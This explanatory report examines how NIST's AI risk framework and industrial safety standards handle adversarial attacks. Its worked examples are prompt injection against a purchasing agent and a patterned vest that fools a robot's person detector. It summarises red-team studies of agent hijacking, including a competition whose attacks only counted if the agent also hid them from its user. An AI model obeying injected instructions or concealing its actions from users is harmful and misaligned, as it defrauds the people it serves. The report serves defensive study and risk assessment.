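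In the companion documents' favour, only five of the 193 threats received no coverage from any framework, which suggests that at least one framework covers each of the other 188 (97%) to some extent. The frameworks also have different strengths. OWASP's did best on design, while a toolkit from the US Defense Department's AI office, the CDAO, did best on development and operation. A company that combined the frameworks would therefore do better than the individual scores suggest. But it would have to find the right passages in as many as 16 documents, and some of the coverage may be only a brief mention.

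### After an attack succeeds

NIST has less guidance on responding to successful attacks than on preventing them. In its report on the May 2026 incident workshop, NIST lists several areas for future work besides revising its incident response guidelines, SP 800-61. These include collecting evidence, sharing information about attacks, and helping model developers prepare for incidents.

The purchasing agent shows why evidence of an attack can be hard to gather. Investigators may find no malicious software, as they might after an ordinary break-in, because the attacker's e-mail is only text and the agent's program is unchanged. To find the cause, the distributor needs the e-mail, the exact version of the model, the agent's standing instructions and a log of its actions. The distributor has the e-mail, but the agent's seller may keep the log, and a third company may run the model. If the seller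 deletes its logs after 30 days and an accountant notices the false order after 45, the distributor may never learn what happened.

Repair is also harder. The distributor can block the sender's address, but the attacker can use another. The distributor can't retrain the model itself, and the developer may not know about the attack unless somebody reports it. A better model might also have new weaknesses. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that supports continuously monitoring and updating AI security. If organisations have to keep updating their defences, they also need to know who should report an attack to whom.

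### An audit of all the documents together

The Guelph audit examined each framework without its companions, and Nguyen and colleagues scored each framework separately. Neither study can settle whether the documents are sufficient in combination. A combined audit could start from attacks in public incident reports, so that nobody could choose the threats to favour a particular framework. For each attack, two reviewers would independently answer four questions:

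- Does any document name the attack?
- Does any document explain how to test for it?
- Does any document link it to a specific control?
- Does any document give a pass mark, or a method for setting one?

The reviewers would first count only final documents, then add the drafts. Suppose the final documents name 85 of 100 attacks but link only 20 to a control. If adding the drafts raises the number linked to a control to 70, NIST could solve most of the problem by finishing the drafts. If it raises the number only to 25, NIST's plan has a gap that finishing the drafts would not close.

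For the attack on the purchasing agent, NIST's documents would pass the first question and partly pass the second, because the Generative AI Profile recommends a red-team test without specifying how to run it. They would fail the other two questions with or without the overlay outline. For the patterned vest, they would do slightly better with the outline included, because it links evasion to several controls, but a reviewer would have to decide whether threat modelling counts as a safeguard.

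The reviewers should also record how long each answer takes to find. An expert may know that AC-06 limits the damage from prompt injection. If a purchasing manager can't find that in the companion documents within a day, the documents cover the attack only for companies that already employ an expert.

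## Can the risk from an adaptive attacker be measured?

A company that has found the relevant attack in NIST's taxonomy still has to decide how much to worry about it. Under the AI RMF's Measure function, an organisation assesses risks and tracks them over time. This is fairly straightforward for faults, which the organisation can count, but harder for attacks, because an attacker chooses when to cause a failure and keeps changing methods until one works.

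### Why averages work for accidents

Yesterday's 500 encounters are a reasonable guide to tomorrow's because the warehouse staff don't choose their clothes according to the weaknesses of the robot's camera model. But a person who has found an input that always makes the model fail can cause a miss on every approach. The supplier's average of one miss every 200 days doesn't measure that risk, even though it remains correct for everyone else.

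Suppose a person can appear to the model in a million equally common ways, and the model fails to detect the person in ten of them. It would therefore miss ordinary workers once in 100,000 encounters. If the software company fixes nine of the ten weaknesses, accidental misses fall by 90%, but an attacker who finds the tenth still succeeds every time.

Random checks have the same problem. In a January 2024 NIST news release, Alina Oprea, who co-wrote the taxonomy, said that an attacker may need to control only a few dozen training samples to poison a model. If 30 of 100,000 training photographs are poisoned and the team inspects 1,000 at random, it has a 26% chance of seeing at least one poisoned photograph, and it might not recognise it.

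Multiplying likelihood by magnitude also works best when neither affects the other. If the distributor raises its purchasing agent's order limit from $10,000 to $50,000, the agent is no more likely to make an honest mistake. But the higher limit may attract more attackers, so the likelihood of an attack can rise along with the possible loss.

The company could instead divide the likelihood into two parts:

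expected loss per year = attempts per year × success rate × loss per success

A red-team exercise gives a rough estimate of the success rate, and the order limit gives the maximum loss from one order. With a 3% success rate and a $10,000 loss, the expected loss is $300 a year if one hostile e-mail arrives each year and $300,000 if 1,000 arrive. The distributor doesn't know which number of e-mails is closer to what it will receive, and better testing of the agent wouldn't help it find out.

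### The effect of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attack independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 18% after ten attempts and about 87% after 100 (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). A safeguard that stops 98% of attacks is therefore weak protection against someone who can keep trying.

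The formula can also help set a pass mark. To keep the chance of a successful attack below 5% over 100 attempts, the success rate per attempt must be about one in 2,000 or lower. By the rule of three, confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about 6,000 hostile attempts with no successes. The result would still apply only to attacks like those in the test.

Independence means that the result of one attempt doesn't change the chances of the next. Attempts often aren't independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate the risk. If 2% of companies have an agent that obeys a particular e-mail every time and the other 98% have one that never does, sending it 100 times to one company has only a 2% chance of success. But an attacker who learns from failures does better than the formula predicts. If the success rate is 2% for the first 50 attempts and 10% for the next 50, the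 chance of at least one success is 99.8%.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has measured how much repeating an attack raises its chance of success. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first released in January 2025, describes tests of agent hijacking, a form of indirect prompt injection in which an agent carries out a harmful task for the attacker. For five such tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

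If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always succeed. But success rates differ widely between tasks, and some attacks probably fail for the same reason each time they are repeated. An average of 80% could arise, for example, if repeated attacks always succeeded eventually on four of the five tasks and never on the fifth. A company would underestimate the risk if it relied on the single-attempt figure, and overestimate it if it put 57% into a formula that assumes independent attempts.

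The tasks also differed in the harm they could cause, from sending a harmless e-mail to stealing a user's files. CAISI therefore recommends looking at each task separately. Suppose one attack succeeds 90% of the time and costs the victim $10, while another succeeds 20% of the time and costs $100,000. The expected losses are $9 and $20,000 per attempt, a difference that the average success rate of 55% doesn't show.

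### NIST on the limits of defences

NIST warned in the 2024 release that no foolproof method existed for protecting AI from misdirection. Apostol Vassilev, the taxonomy's first-listed author, said that anyone who claimed to have solved the theoretical problems was "selling snake oil".

In the 2025 edition of the taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues call the design of defences "an inherently ad hoc and fallible process", because many tasks have no learning method with proven security. They add that complete robustness may be mathematically impossible without further assumptions. Recognising an adversarial example is no easier than classifying it correctly, so a company can't protect a weak model simply by putting a detector in front of it. Engineers in aviation and cryptography sometimes prove mathematically that a system meets its specification, but such proofs are expensive and do not yet scale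 to the largest AI models.

Measuring the defences is difficult too. Vassilev and colleagues report a "lack of reliable benchmarks" for defences against evasion and poisoning. Researchers make different assumptions and use different methods, so their results often can't be compared. A good defence also has to withstand attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Vassilev and colleagues want researchers to try to break their own defences, and note that many new ones look powerful at first but prove weak when someone tries to break them.

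This makes MEASURE 2.7 harder to apply than it looks. The Playbook suggests security metrics, but NIST's own specialists say the field lacks reliable ones. The AI RMF allows for this lack of reliable metrics, so the warehouse team was following the framework when it wrote "unknown" for the likelihood of an attack.

A defence can also make ordinary performance worse. Suppose the software company retrains the camera model so that the patterned vest works in 10% of approaches instead of 30%, but ordinary misses double to two in 100,000. With 500 encounters a day, the new model causes 0.005 extra ordinary misses a day and prevents an average of 0.2 misses each time someone approaches in the vest. Retraining therefore reduces total misses only if someone approaches in the vest more than once every 40 days. The team can measure everything in this comparison except how often people will do so.

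In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) shows that no set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. The argument extends to AI a result by the mathematician Kurt Gödel, who proved that no finite set of rules can establish every mathematical truth. The proof that NIST announced in June 2026 also uses Gödel's logic.

The result rules out a perfect score, but imperfect systems can differ greatly in how long an attacker would need to find a successful prompt. The distributor needs to know that time and how much damage the prompt would do, and the result doesn't establish either.

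### Tests against attackers who adapt

Researchers often test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences for language models against attackers who could study each one and adapt to it. The tests used several kinds of automated attack and a public competition with more than 500 participants. The attack success rate was above 90% against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for the majority.

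Testing against a fixed list of known attacks can greatly understate the risk. Against two of the defences, known attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. This is a good reason for caution about the STRIDE-AI test, which does not appear to have included an adaptive attacker.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large amounts of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, not how much it would cost. Their results are strong evidence that the original tests were too easy, but a criminal with a small budget might not have broken the same defences. They also kept each defence's original test conditions where they could, so their figures can't be used to rank the 12 defences.

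CAISI found a similar change in its hijacking tests, which used simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tasks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time against an agent running on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, and the strongest succeeded 81% of the time.

The red-teamers developed the new attacks on one set of office tasks and tested them on another, so the 81% does not come from tailoring the attacks to the test tasks. The attacks also worked in the other three settings. An attacker may therefore not need to know much about the distributor's e-mail system to hijack its purchasing agent.

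The largest of these tests was a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent also hid it from the user in its final answer. Attacks succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

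| Test | What the attackers faced | Who attacked | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | One agent in simulated office tasks | Red-teamers from two government bodies | 11% with the best earlier attack, 81% with the best new one |
| Nasr and colleagues | 12 published defences | Automated attackers and more than 500 people | Above 90% against most |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 13 models in 41 scenarios | 464 people | 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model |

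The rates in the table measure different things. In the competition, every failed experiment counts as an attempt. If someone fails 199 times and then finds an attack that always works, the recorded success rate is 0.5%, even though the attack will work on the next victim. Automated attackers like those Nasr and colleagues used also try many versions, but tests that use them measure whether the search eventually succeeds.

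Even within the competition, the success rate depends on what the researchers count. Participants could try an attack privately before submitting it for judging, and they made 67,634 submissions. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) points out that an attack success rate is specific to one test session, may not be reproducible, and depends on the choice of test inputs. It suggests averaging many runs, which would make the figure more stable but still wouldn't show how often an attacker who has found the best attack would succeed.

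Attacks were also easier in the competition than in real life, because participants could read the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to an attack in a single exchange, not as an estimate of how often attacks happen. However, real attackers can adapt over several exchanges, which the competition did not allow.

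The results are more useful for comparing models. Most models faced between 130 and 160 different attackers, and the success rate did not clearly depend on that number. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also reports that attacks that worked on the more resistant models tended to work on the less resistant ones, but not the other way round. This suggests that the ranking reflects a real difference in how well the models resist attacks.

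How much the difference matters depends on the number of attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 would succeed at least once about 39% of the time against the strongest model and almost always against the weakest. With 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success against the strongest would be above 99%. Successes in the competition grew roughly in line with attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked.

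Risk is also harder to measure when one attack works on several models. According to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*, a single attack in an earlier competition succeeded 58%, 50% and 45% of the time on three Google models. Companies that use related models can't treat their risks as independent, because one new attack may affect them all at about the same time.

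All of these tests concern language models. Attacking the warehouse robot takes more effort because the attacker has to print a pattern and walk up to the machine, which rules out making 1,000 attempts in an afternoon. But an attacker who has an identical robot at home can practise there, and may need only one attempt in the warehouse.

### Formulas and rules for scoring the risk

Several researchers have tried to give organisations the numbers that the AI RMF leaves out. Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, propose a composite score based on more than 1,200 reported AI incidents. They sort problems into 29 groups and give each a likelihood *L* and an impact *I* from 0 to 5. The likelihood depends on how often the problem appears in a public incident database compared with the others. The basic score is

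*U* = 1 − e^(−*kLI*)

where a larger *k* makes the score rise faster. The final score combines *U* with five modifiers, which cover the social setting, the expected level of oversight, technical weaknesses, the exposure of the system and the risk left after safeguards. The method then varies the inputs at random 10,000 times to show how uncertain the result is.

Muhammad and colleagues want the formula to amplify the highest risks, but its curve flattens as risk increases, so serious and extreme risks get nearly the same score. If *LI* runs from 0 to 1 and *k* is 4, a rise from 0.2 to 0.4 adds about 0.25 to the score, while a rise from 0.8 to 1 adds only about 0.02.

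Estimating the likelihood of attacks is the bigger problem. The patterned vest belongs to "adversarial input attacks", which have 17 recorded incidents and rank 16th of the 29 groups. That rank is based on incidents people noticed and reported, so it can miss hidden attacks. The example simulation varies the likelihood by only 10% in either direction, but in the warehouse, putting on the vest raises the chance of a miss by a factor of 30,000.

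CORTEX uses records of real attacks as inputs, so the same incidents can't independently test whether its scores predict the next attack. The data also need checking, because the counts for the 29 groups add up to 624, about half the number of incidents that Muhammad and colleagues say they sorted.

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) describes a rule-based method that does not use likelihood. The method starts from the attack techniques in MITRE ATLAS. An assessor scores each of a project's security controls from 0 to 3, based on evidence such as configuration files and scan reports. Fixed rules turn these scores into a feasibility level for each technique, also from 0 to 3, and a separate setting gives the technique's impact. Two assessors who enter the same scores always get the same result.

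Huang and colleagues proved that the rules behave consistently. For example, strengthening a control never makes an attack look more feasible. They then applied the method to five open-source AI projects and raised the scores of certain controls to the maximum. A summary index fell from 198 to 184 for one project and from 324 to 266 for another. But the worst remaining technique was as feasible as before because the controls against it were still missing, a fact that an average would have hidden.

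Huang and colleagues also made real changes to copies of the projects, such as adding automatic security scans, and the scores changed in response. This evaluation tests whether the score follows the controls, not whether the projects became harder to attack. A project's score could fall from 324 to 266 while the project remained just as easy to break into. They acknowledge that feasibility is not a probability, and that the method does not model how often attackers try or how they adapt. It does assume that an attacker with the necessary access can try repeatedly, which is a sensible starting point.

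Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, keep probability but update it continually while the system runs. They define risk as expected harm:

*R* = ∫ *L*(*ω*) *p*(*ω*) d*ω*

Here *ω* is a possible outcome, *L*(*ω*) is the harm it causes and *p*(*ω*) is its probability density. For a short list of outcomes, the integral becomes a sum. If the purchasing agent has a 20% chance each month of a $500 mistake and a 1% chance of a $10,000 false order, the expected harm is $100 + $100 = $200 a month. If an attacker finds an e-mail that always triggers the false order and sends it once a month, the 1% becomes 100% and the expected harm rises to $10,100 a month.

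CENTRY divides the risk approximately into parts due to data, hardware and models, and compares their total with a risk budget:

*R*(data) + *R*(hardware) + *R*(model) ≤ *B*(data) + *B*(hardware) + *B*(model)

Because the software can't observe these risks directly, it predicts how the AI system will behave and revises its estimates of the three parts when the behavior differs from the prediction. It can then change the system's data, computing resources or models to reduce the risk.

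This estimate suits attacks better than a fixed score because it can change after an attack begins. But it depends on the attack causing unusual behaviour, and an order for brake pads from a new supplier may look normal. The attacker is not one of the three components, although Banerjee and Raju say that users can add others. Their mathematical guarantees hold only under stated assumptions, and their demonstration, which they describe as an illustrative example, does not test the method against real attacks.

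### Managing attacks without a probability

Security managers can reply that they have never had reliable probabilities. A shopkeeper keeps only $200 in the till to limit what a robber can take, and doesn't calculate the chance of a robbery first.

NIST's taxonomy supports this approach. Because existing defences do not stop every attack, Vassilev and colleagues suggest that designers may assume prompt injection will sometimes succeed when a model reads untrusted material. Designers can then use several models with different permissions, or let a model reach untrusted sources only through a tightly defined interface. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Warns of Significant Limitations in AI/ML Security Mitigations* highlights the taxonomy's related point that organisations need practices beyond adversarial testing to manage these risks.

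The most the purchasing agent can lose is its daily order limit multiplied by the number of days before somebody notices. With a limit of $2,000 and a weekly check of all orders, this is $14,000. The figure does not depend on how clever the attacker is, provided the agent can't change its own limit and somebody does the check.

The company still needs a rough idea of likelihood to decide how much to spend. Suppose the limit and the checks cost $3,000 a year in staff time and reduce the worst loss from $200,000 to $14,000. They are worth the money if such an attack happens more than once every 62 years on average. A manager who can't say whether to expect one every two years or every 20 can still decide with some confidence.

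Monitoring can also limit the harm to people, even if nobody predicted the attack. Suppose someone wearing the patterned vest approaches the robot once a day. If the vest causes a miss 30% of the time and the scanner logs 90% of those misses, the robot would reach its threshold of two logged misses after about a week on average, and the company would withdraw it from service.

This works only if the first successful attacks are survivable. A week of warning is no help if the first attack releases thousands of medical records or opens the wrong valve. Limits also make an agent less useful, because one that needs approval for every purchase saves little time. But the limits are usually simpler than the model, so the company can test them more thoroughly. Checking that the software rejects every order above $2,000 is much easier than checking that no e-mail can fool a language model.

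### Evidence that would settle the matter

The most direct test would be to predict which agents are at risk and then count the successful attacks. Researchers could score 1,000 agents with CORTEX, the ATLAS rules and a standard red-team exercise, then follow them for a year. The scores would contain useful information if attackers succeeded against 30 of the 500 agents with the worst scores and 10 of the other 500, but not if the numbers were about equal. Companies would have to investigate well enough to find hidden attacks and honestly report every successful one, including those that caused no loss.

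Decoys could help researchers estimate the missing attempt rate. Researchers could set up purchasing agents for invented companies, with no real money behind them, and count the hostile e-mails that arrive. This could show whether an ordinary company should expect one attempt a year or 1,000, but not how often a determined enemy would attack a particular company.

It would also help to give the same system to several red teams that have equal time and money and do not share their results. If one team needs six hours to get past a defence and another needs six weeks, the time-to-bypass depends more on the team than on the defence. If the teams disagree on exact times but agree on which of five systems is hardest to break, a company can still use the results to choose a supplier. The exercise would need repeating with new attacks after each major update, since the old attacks would soon become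 another fixed list.

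## Do industrial safety rules already cover AI that acts physically?

Industrial safety rules cover the warehouse robot's brakes, scanner and stop button in far more detail than the AI RMF does, but they only partly cover its learned person detector. Defenders of the AI RMF can cite these rules in answer to critics of its thin treatment of physical harm, because engineers have been writing them for decades and NIST tells its readers to take cues from established practice.

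### How functional safety works

Functional safety is the discipline of making safety functions work reliably. Its main general standard is IEC 61508, and several industries have their own versions, including ISO 26262 for road vehicles and ISO 13849 for machinery control systems. Functional safety work has four steps.

1. **List the hazards.** Engineers go through each function and consider how it could go wrong, often with guide words such as "none", "late", "too weak" and "when not needed". If the robot brakes when it doesn't need to, a crate may slide off onto someone's foot. The warehouse team never considered that.
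2. **Set the reliability each safety function needs.** ISO 13849 has a chart for this with three inputs: how bad the injury could be, how often people are exposed, and whether they can usually get out of the way. For the robot, the answers are a broken leg, 500 times a day, and yes. The chart gives performance level d on a scale from a to e, which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours.
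3. **Design for it.** Engineers choose parts with known failure rates, duplicate the critical ones, add circuits that detect faults, and make the machine stop if it loses power.
4. **Prove it.** They calculate the failure rate of the whole function, introduce faults on purpose, trace every hazard to a requirement and every requirement to a test, and have someone independent check the work. After a change to the design, they repeat the affected steps.

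The second step gives the team a number based on the danger rather than on how much risk the company is willing to accept. The team could not find such a number in the AI RMF.

IEC 61508 has four *safety integrity levels* (SILs), each with two failure-rate bands. One band is for functions that a plant needs no more than once a year, such as closing a valve to prevent a tank from overflowing. The other is for functions in frequent or constant use, such as braking a robot.

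| Level | Chance of failing when needed (rarely used functions) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequently used functions) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

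Performance level d has the same band as SIL 2.

For a rarely used part, the result depends heavily on testing. Suppose the overflow valve develops a dangerous fault once in a million hours on average, and nobody notices until the next test. The average chance that it is already broken when the tank fills is roughly

failure rate × time between tests ÷ 2

If the valve is tested every year (8,760 hours), its average probability of failing on demand is 0.000001 × 8,760 ÷ 2, or about 0.4%, which falls within SIL 2. If it is tested every ten years, the probability is about 4%, and the valve reaches only SIL 1.

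### Why a learned model fits badly

If the robot works ten hours a day, its camera model misses a person about once in 2,000 hours. Level d allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, so the model would have to miss people 500 times less often. By the rule of three, confirming that rate would take three million hours without a miss, or about 820 years for one robot.

Strictly, even this comparison is too favorable to the model, because the bands in IEC 61508 are for random hardware failures, such as a chip burning out. Missing a person is a different kind of error. The camera, chip and program can all work perfectly and still give the wrong answer, and they will give it again whenever the same picture appears. A supplier could truthfully say that the camera's electronics meet SIL 2 even if the model overlooks kneeling workers.

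IEC 61508 addresses software errors by setting rules for how engineers develop the software. They write a complete specification, turn it into code, and check each part of the code against the specification. This works for a rule such as "cut the power if the door is open". But nobody can write a complete specification for "detect people", which is why engineers use a learned model. The training photographs take the place of the specification, and if they include no kneeling workers, no document shows the omission. A reviewer also cannot find the part of the model that deals with kneeling, because the model's behaviour is spread over millions of numbers.

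The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 mentions artificial intelligence as a technique for correcting faults and recommends against using it at safety integrity level (SIL) 2 and above. Feng and colleagues describe this tradition of safety engineering as mature but concentrated on a robot's hardware and system software, the layers below the learned model.

### Standards for vehicles

Carmakers met this problem early, and their standards go furthest in dealing with it. ISO 26262 covers harm from parts and programs that malfunction. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm from a system that works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation, a shortcoming called a *functional insufficiency*. The shortcoming can be in the specification, such as when it doesn't account for people kneeling, or in performance, such as when low sun blinds the camera.

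ISO 21448 sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. Engineers look for conditions that could trigger a hazardous response, improve the system or restrict its use, and test whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They also search for unknown hazards, for example by driving long distances or generating random simulations, and keep monitoring the car after it goes on sale. For the robot, the wet floor is a known hazard, while the kneeling worker was an unknown one until the near miss with the forklift.

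ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, which carmakers handle under a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434. So if a worker's striped jacket happens to hide him from the camera, the problem falls under ISO 21448, but if someone prints the same stripes on purpose, it falls to the security team. This split is odd because the model's weakness and the possible injury are the same in both cases.

ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, extends both vehicle safety standards to AI. It covers the whole life of a model, including the choice of training data, and has engineers argue that the model is safe enough, with evidence for each step. An assessor could ask for proof that the training photographs represent the people the car will meet. That is a big improvement on "evaluate and document", but the standard does not set an acceptable miss rate for pedestrians. It is a *publicly available specification*,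 which ISO uses to publish guidance before there is full agreement on an international standard.

### Standards for robots and machinery

ISO 10218 is the main standard for industrial robots. The current edition, from 2025, replaced one from 2011. It incorporates ISO/TS 15066, earlier guidance on robots that work beside people, which sets limits for the force, pressure and energy of contact with the human body. It also covers cybersecurity where this affects safety.

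The guidance on working beside people contains the kind of stopping rule that the warehouse team was looking for. A robot has to keep a distance of at least

the person's movement + the robot's movement before braking + its braking distance + margins for error

If the robot doesn't measure how fast people move, engineers assume that people walk towards it at 1.6 m/s. At that speed, a person covers 2.08 metres in the 1.3 seconds the warehouse robot needs to stop on a dry floor. Adding the other 0.45 and 0.75 metres gives a distance of about 3.3 metres before the margins. The team had assumed 1 m/s and arrived at 2.5 metres. On the wet floor, using 1.6 m/s instead raises the distance from 4.25 to about 5.6 metres.

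ISO 10218 is meant for robot arms and the cells around them, so the team would be applying the formula outside its intended use. ISO 3691-4, which covers driverless industrial trucks, is a closer match for a robot that carries crates. It requires performance level d for detecting people and describes a test in which the truck must stop for cylinders of a fixed size that represent a leg and a person on the floor.

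This test works well for a laser scanner, which reacts to any solid object, but it is nearly meaningless for the camera model. A model that has learned to recognise people may correctly ignore a cylinder, and even if it stops for the cylinder, it may still miss a kneeling worker. The standard answers the team's question about what to put in front of the robot, but it assumes that the sensor doesn't need to identify what it detects.

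In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation will replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. Unlike most standards, it is binding. Manufacturers will have to design control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable attempts by outsiders to create a hazard. If a machine uses machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour" to perform a safety function, an independent body will have to assess that part before the machine is sold. The EU AI Act, by contrast, lets providers of most high-risk systems assess those systems themselves.

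Much will depend on how authorities interpret "self-evolving". A model that keeps learning in the warehouse clearly qualifies, but the robot's camera model is a less clear case because it stays the same between updates. A manufacturer can also avoid the question by assigning the safety function to a scanner and describing the camera as a convenience feature.

ISO and IEC also published a technical report on AI in functional safety across industries, ISO/IEC TR 5469, in 2024. It sorts AI by whether engineers can apply existing safety standards to it fully, only with extra methods, or not at all. It also sorts uses by whether the AI makes the safety decision itself, sits outside the safety function but affects how often the machine needs that function, or has no influence on it. A technical report sets no requirements, so nobody can comply with it or violate it. A follow-up, ISO/IEC TS 22440,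 is meant to set requirements and provide guidance and worked examples.

### A simple controller around the AI

Most engineers avoid having to prove a learned model safe by not relying on it for safety. They let the AI control the machine but put a much simpler controller between the AI and the motors. The simple controller has its own sensor and a few fixed rules, and it can override the AI. Because this controller is small, engineers can verify it by the usual methods, and the AI then needs no integrity level.

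In the warehouse, the simple controller would read the laser scanner and cut the motors if anything solid came too close. The team had added a scanner for this purpose, but it relied on the camera model to catch most people first. A functional safety engineer would not rely on the model at all, so the scanner would have to be good enough even if the model detected nobody. The team assumed that the scanner catches nine people in ten. With 500 encounters a day, it would then miss 50 people daily, which is far too many.

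The design has several weak points.

**The simple sensor has blind spots too.** A scanner at ankle height can't detect a person leaning out from a ladder or a forklift's raised forks. A level d rating covers failures of the electronics and detection of the test cylinders, but not these blind spots.

**AI can reduce the safety margin by making a safety device act more often.** Suppose the waterworks' overflow valve, which is tested yearly, normally has to act once in ten years. It would fail to prevent an overflow about once in 2,300 years. The operator then installs a model that saves electricity by filling the tank to the brim every week. Almost any dangerous fault in the valve will now cause an overflow, because the next full tank arrives long before the next test. The expected interval between overflows falls to about 114 years, even though the valve has not changed and the AI never touched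 it. ISO/IEC TR 5469 recognises this kind of indirect influence, but someone who checked only the valve's certificate would miss it.

**A sequence of individually safe actions can be unsafe.** A controller that limits a pump to between 40% and 60% of full speed would still let an AI model switch between the two every ten seconds, which could damage the pipes. Engineers can add a limit on the rate of change, but only if they anticipate the problem.

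Cautious controllers annoy people. If a robot's scanner stops it for every trolley and dangling strap, staff will be tempted to shrink the scanner's protective zone or tape over the sensor.

The design also presupposes a simple action that is always safe. A drone or a car in traffic may not have one.

### Industrial cybersecurity

A verified controller is not much use if an intruder can rewrite its rules. Under IEC 61508, engineers should therefore analyse the threat if a malicious act is reasonably foreseeable, and the standard refers them to the IEC 62443 series on industrial security. The AI RMF has no such link between MEASURE 2.6 and MEASURE 2.7.

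Under IEC 62443, a company divides its plant into *zones* with similar security needs and controls the connections between them. The distributor might put the scanner's controller in one zone and the camera model, which receives updates over the internet, in another. It then gives each zone a security level from 1 to 4, according to the attacker it should withstand:

- level 1: accidental or casual misuse;
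- level 2: deliberate attack with simple means and general skills;
- level 3: sophisticated attack with moderate resources and knowledge of industrial systems;
- level 4: sophisticated attack with extensive resources and strong motivation.

The company decides which attackers it wants to keep out, then looks up the safeguards for that level, so it doesn't have to estimate how often attacks will happen.

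Those safeguards include passwords, encryption, limits on network traffic and checks on software updates. They would hinder an intruder who tried to tamper with the model, but not someone whose patterned vest confused it. The standards now refer to one another more than before, but different specialists still apply them, so the gaps that Feng and colleagues see between safety and security assessments can remain.

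### Guidance for infrastructure

Companies that run power stations and waterworks have their own guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, published it on 3 December 2025 with eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

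The agencies do not think existing rules are sufficient. They write that international technical standards for AI mostly suit office systems, that AI decisions can be hard to trace in an audit, and that AI "may not meet the rigorous safety standards required" in infrastructure. They add that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

Much of their advice applies the idea of a simple controller to a whole plant:

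- Set thresholds at which the plant goes back to conventional automation or manual control.
- Limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice.
- Send data out of the OT network to the AI system, and give the AI system no permanent connection back in.
- Add the new ways in which an AI system can fail, and the steps for bypassing it, to existing safety and incident procedures.
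- Have suppliers disclose the AI in their products and let the operator switch it off.

The one-way flow of data is especially strong protection. If a model that predicts when a generator needs maintenance is wrong, or an attacker controls it, it can mislead the people who read its predictions, but it cannot send the generator a command.

CISA advises operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real problems. Suppose a waterworks has 200 pumps, two of which are about to fail. A model that flags 90% of failing pumps and 5% of healthy ones will raise about 12 alarms, about ten of them false. Staff may soon stop checking the alarms if most of them are false.

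The guidance is more precise about business goals than about safety. Its worked example is a system meant to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The example sets targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, but requires only that false alarms be "rare". The only risk it lists is replacing equipment too early. It omits the risk that the model misses a failing generator and the operator skips an inspection as a result.

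CISA and its partners also refer operators to the AI RMF for managing risk and to MITRE ATLAS for threats. In the AI RMF, NIST refers readers back to the standards for their sector. The joint guidance is voluntary, like most of the documents it mentions.

NIST has begun work on a document that could connect the two. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced an AI RMF profile for critical infrastructure on 7 April 2026. The profile is meant to address "deterministic behavior, explainability, graceful degradation, and fail-safe operation", and to emphasise resistance to attacks throughout a system's life. The note's examples include robots and vehicles that have several kinds of sensor, redundant safety systems and "deterministic fail-safe controllers". They also include optimisation software that degrades gracefully in bad conditions and alerts its supervisors.

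Terms such as "deterministic" and "graceful degradation" cover the right subjects, but they need numbers and tests to define them. "Deterministic" means that the same input always produces the same output. The warehouse camera model may already meet that condition and still miss the same kneeling worker every time. An operator needs predictability, so that a small change in the light doesn't produce a completely different answer. "Graceful degradation" also means different things for different equipment, because a pump can slow down but a circuit breaker can't open halfway.

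NIST does not appear to have published a draft of the profile by December 2026. Its *Concept Note* web page describes a mailing list and a community of interest for people who want to contribute. Sheh and Stanley invite contributors to report confusing or contradictory guidance and rules that need reinterpreting for AI, which suggests that NIST does not consider the existing rules ready to use unchanged. Because NIST has released a draft successor to version 1.0, the writers will also have to decide which version's core the profile should follow.

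### The Cruise crash

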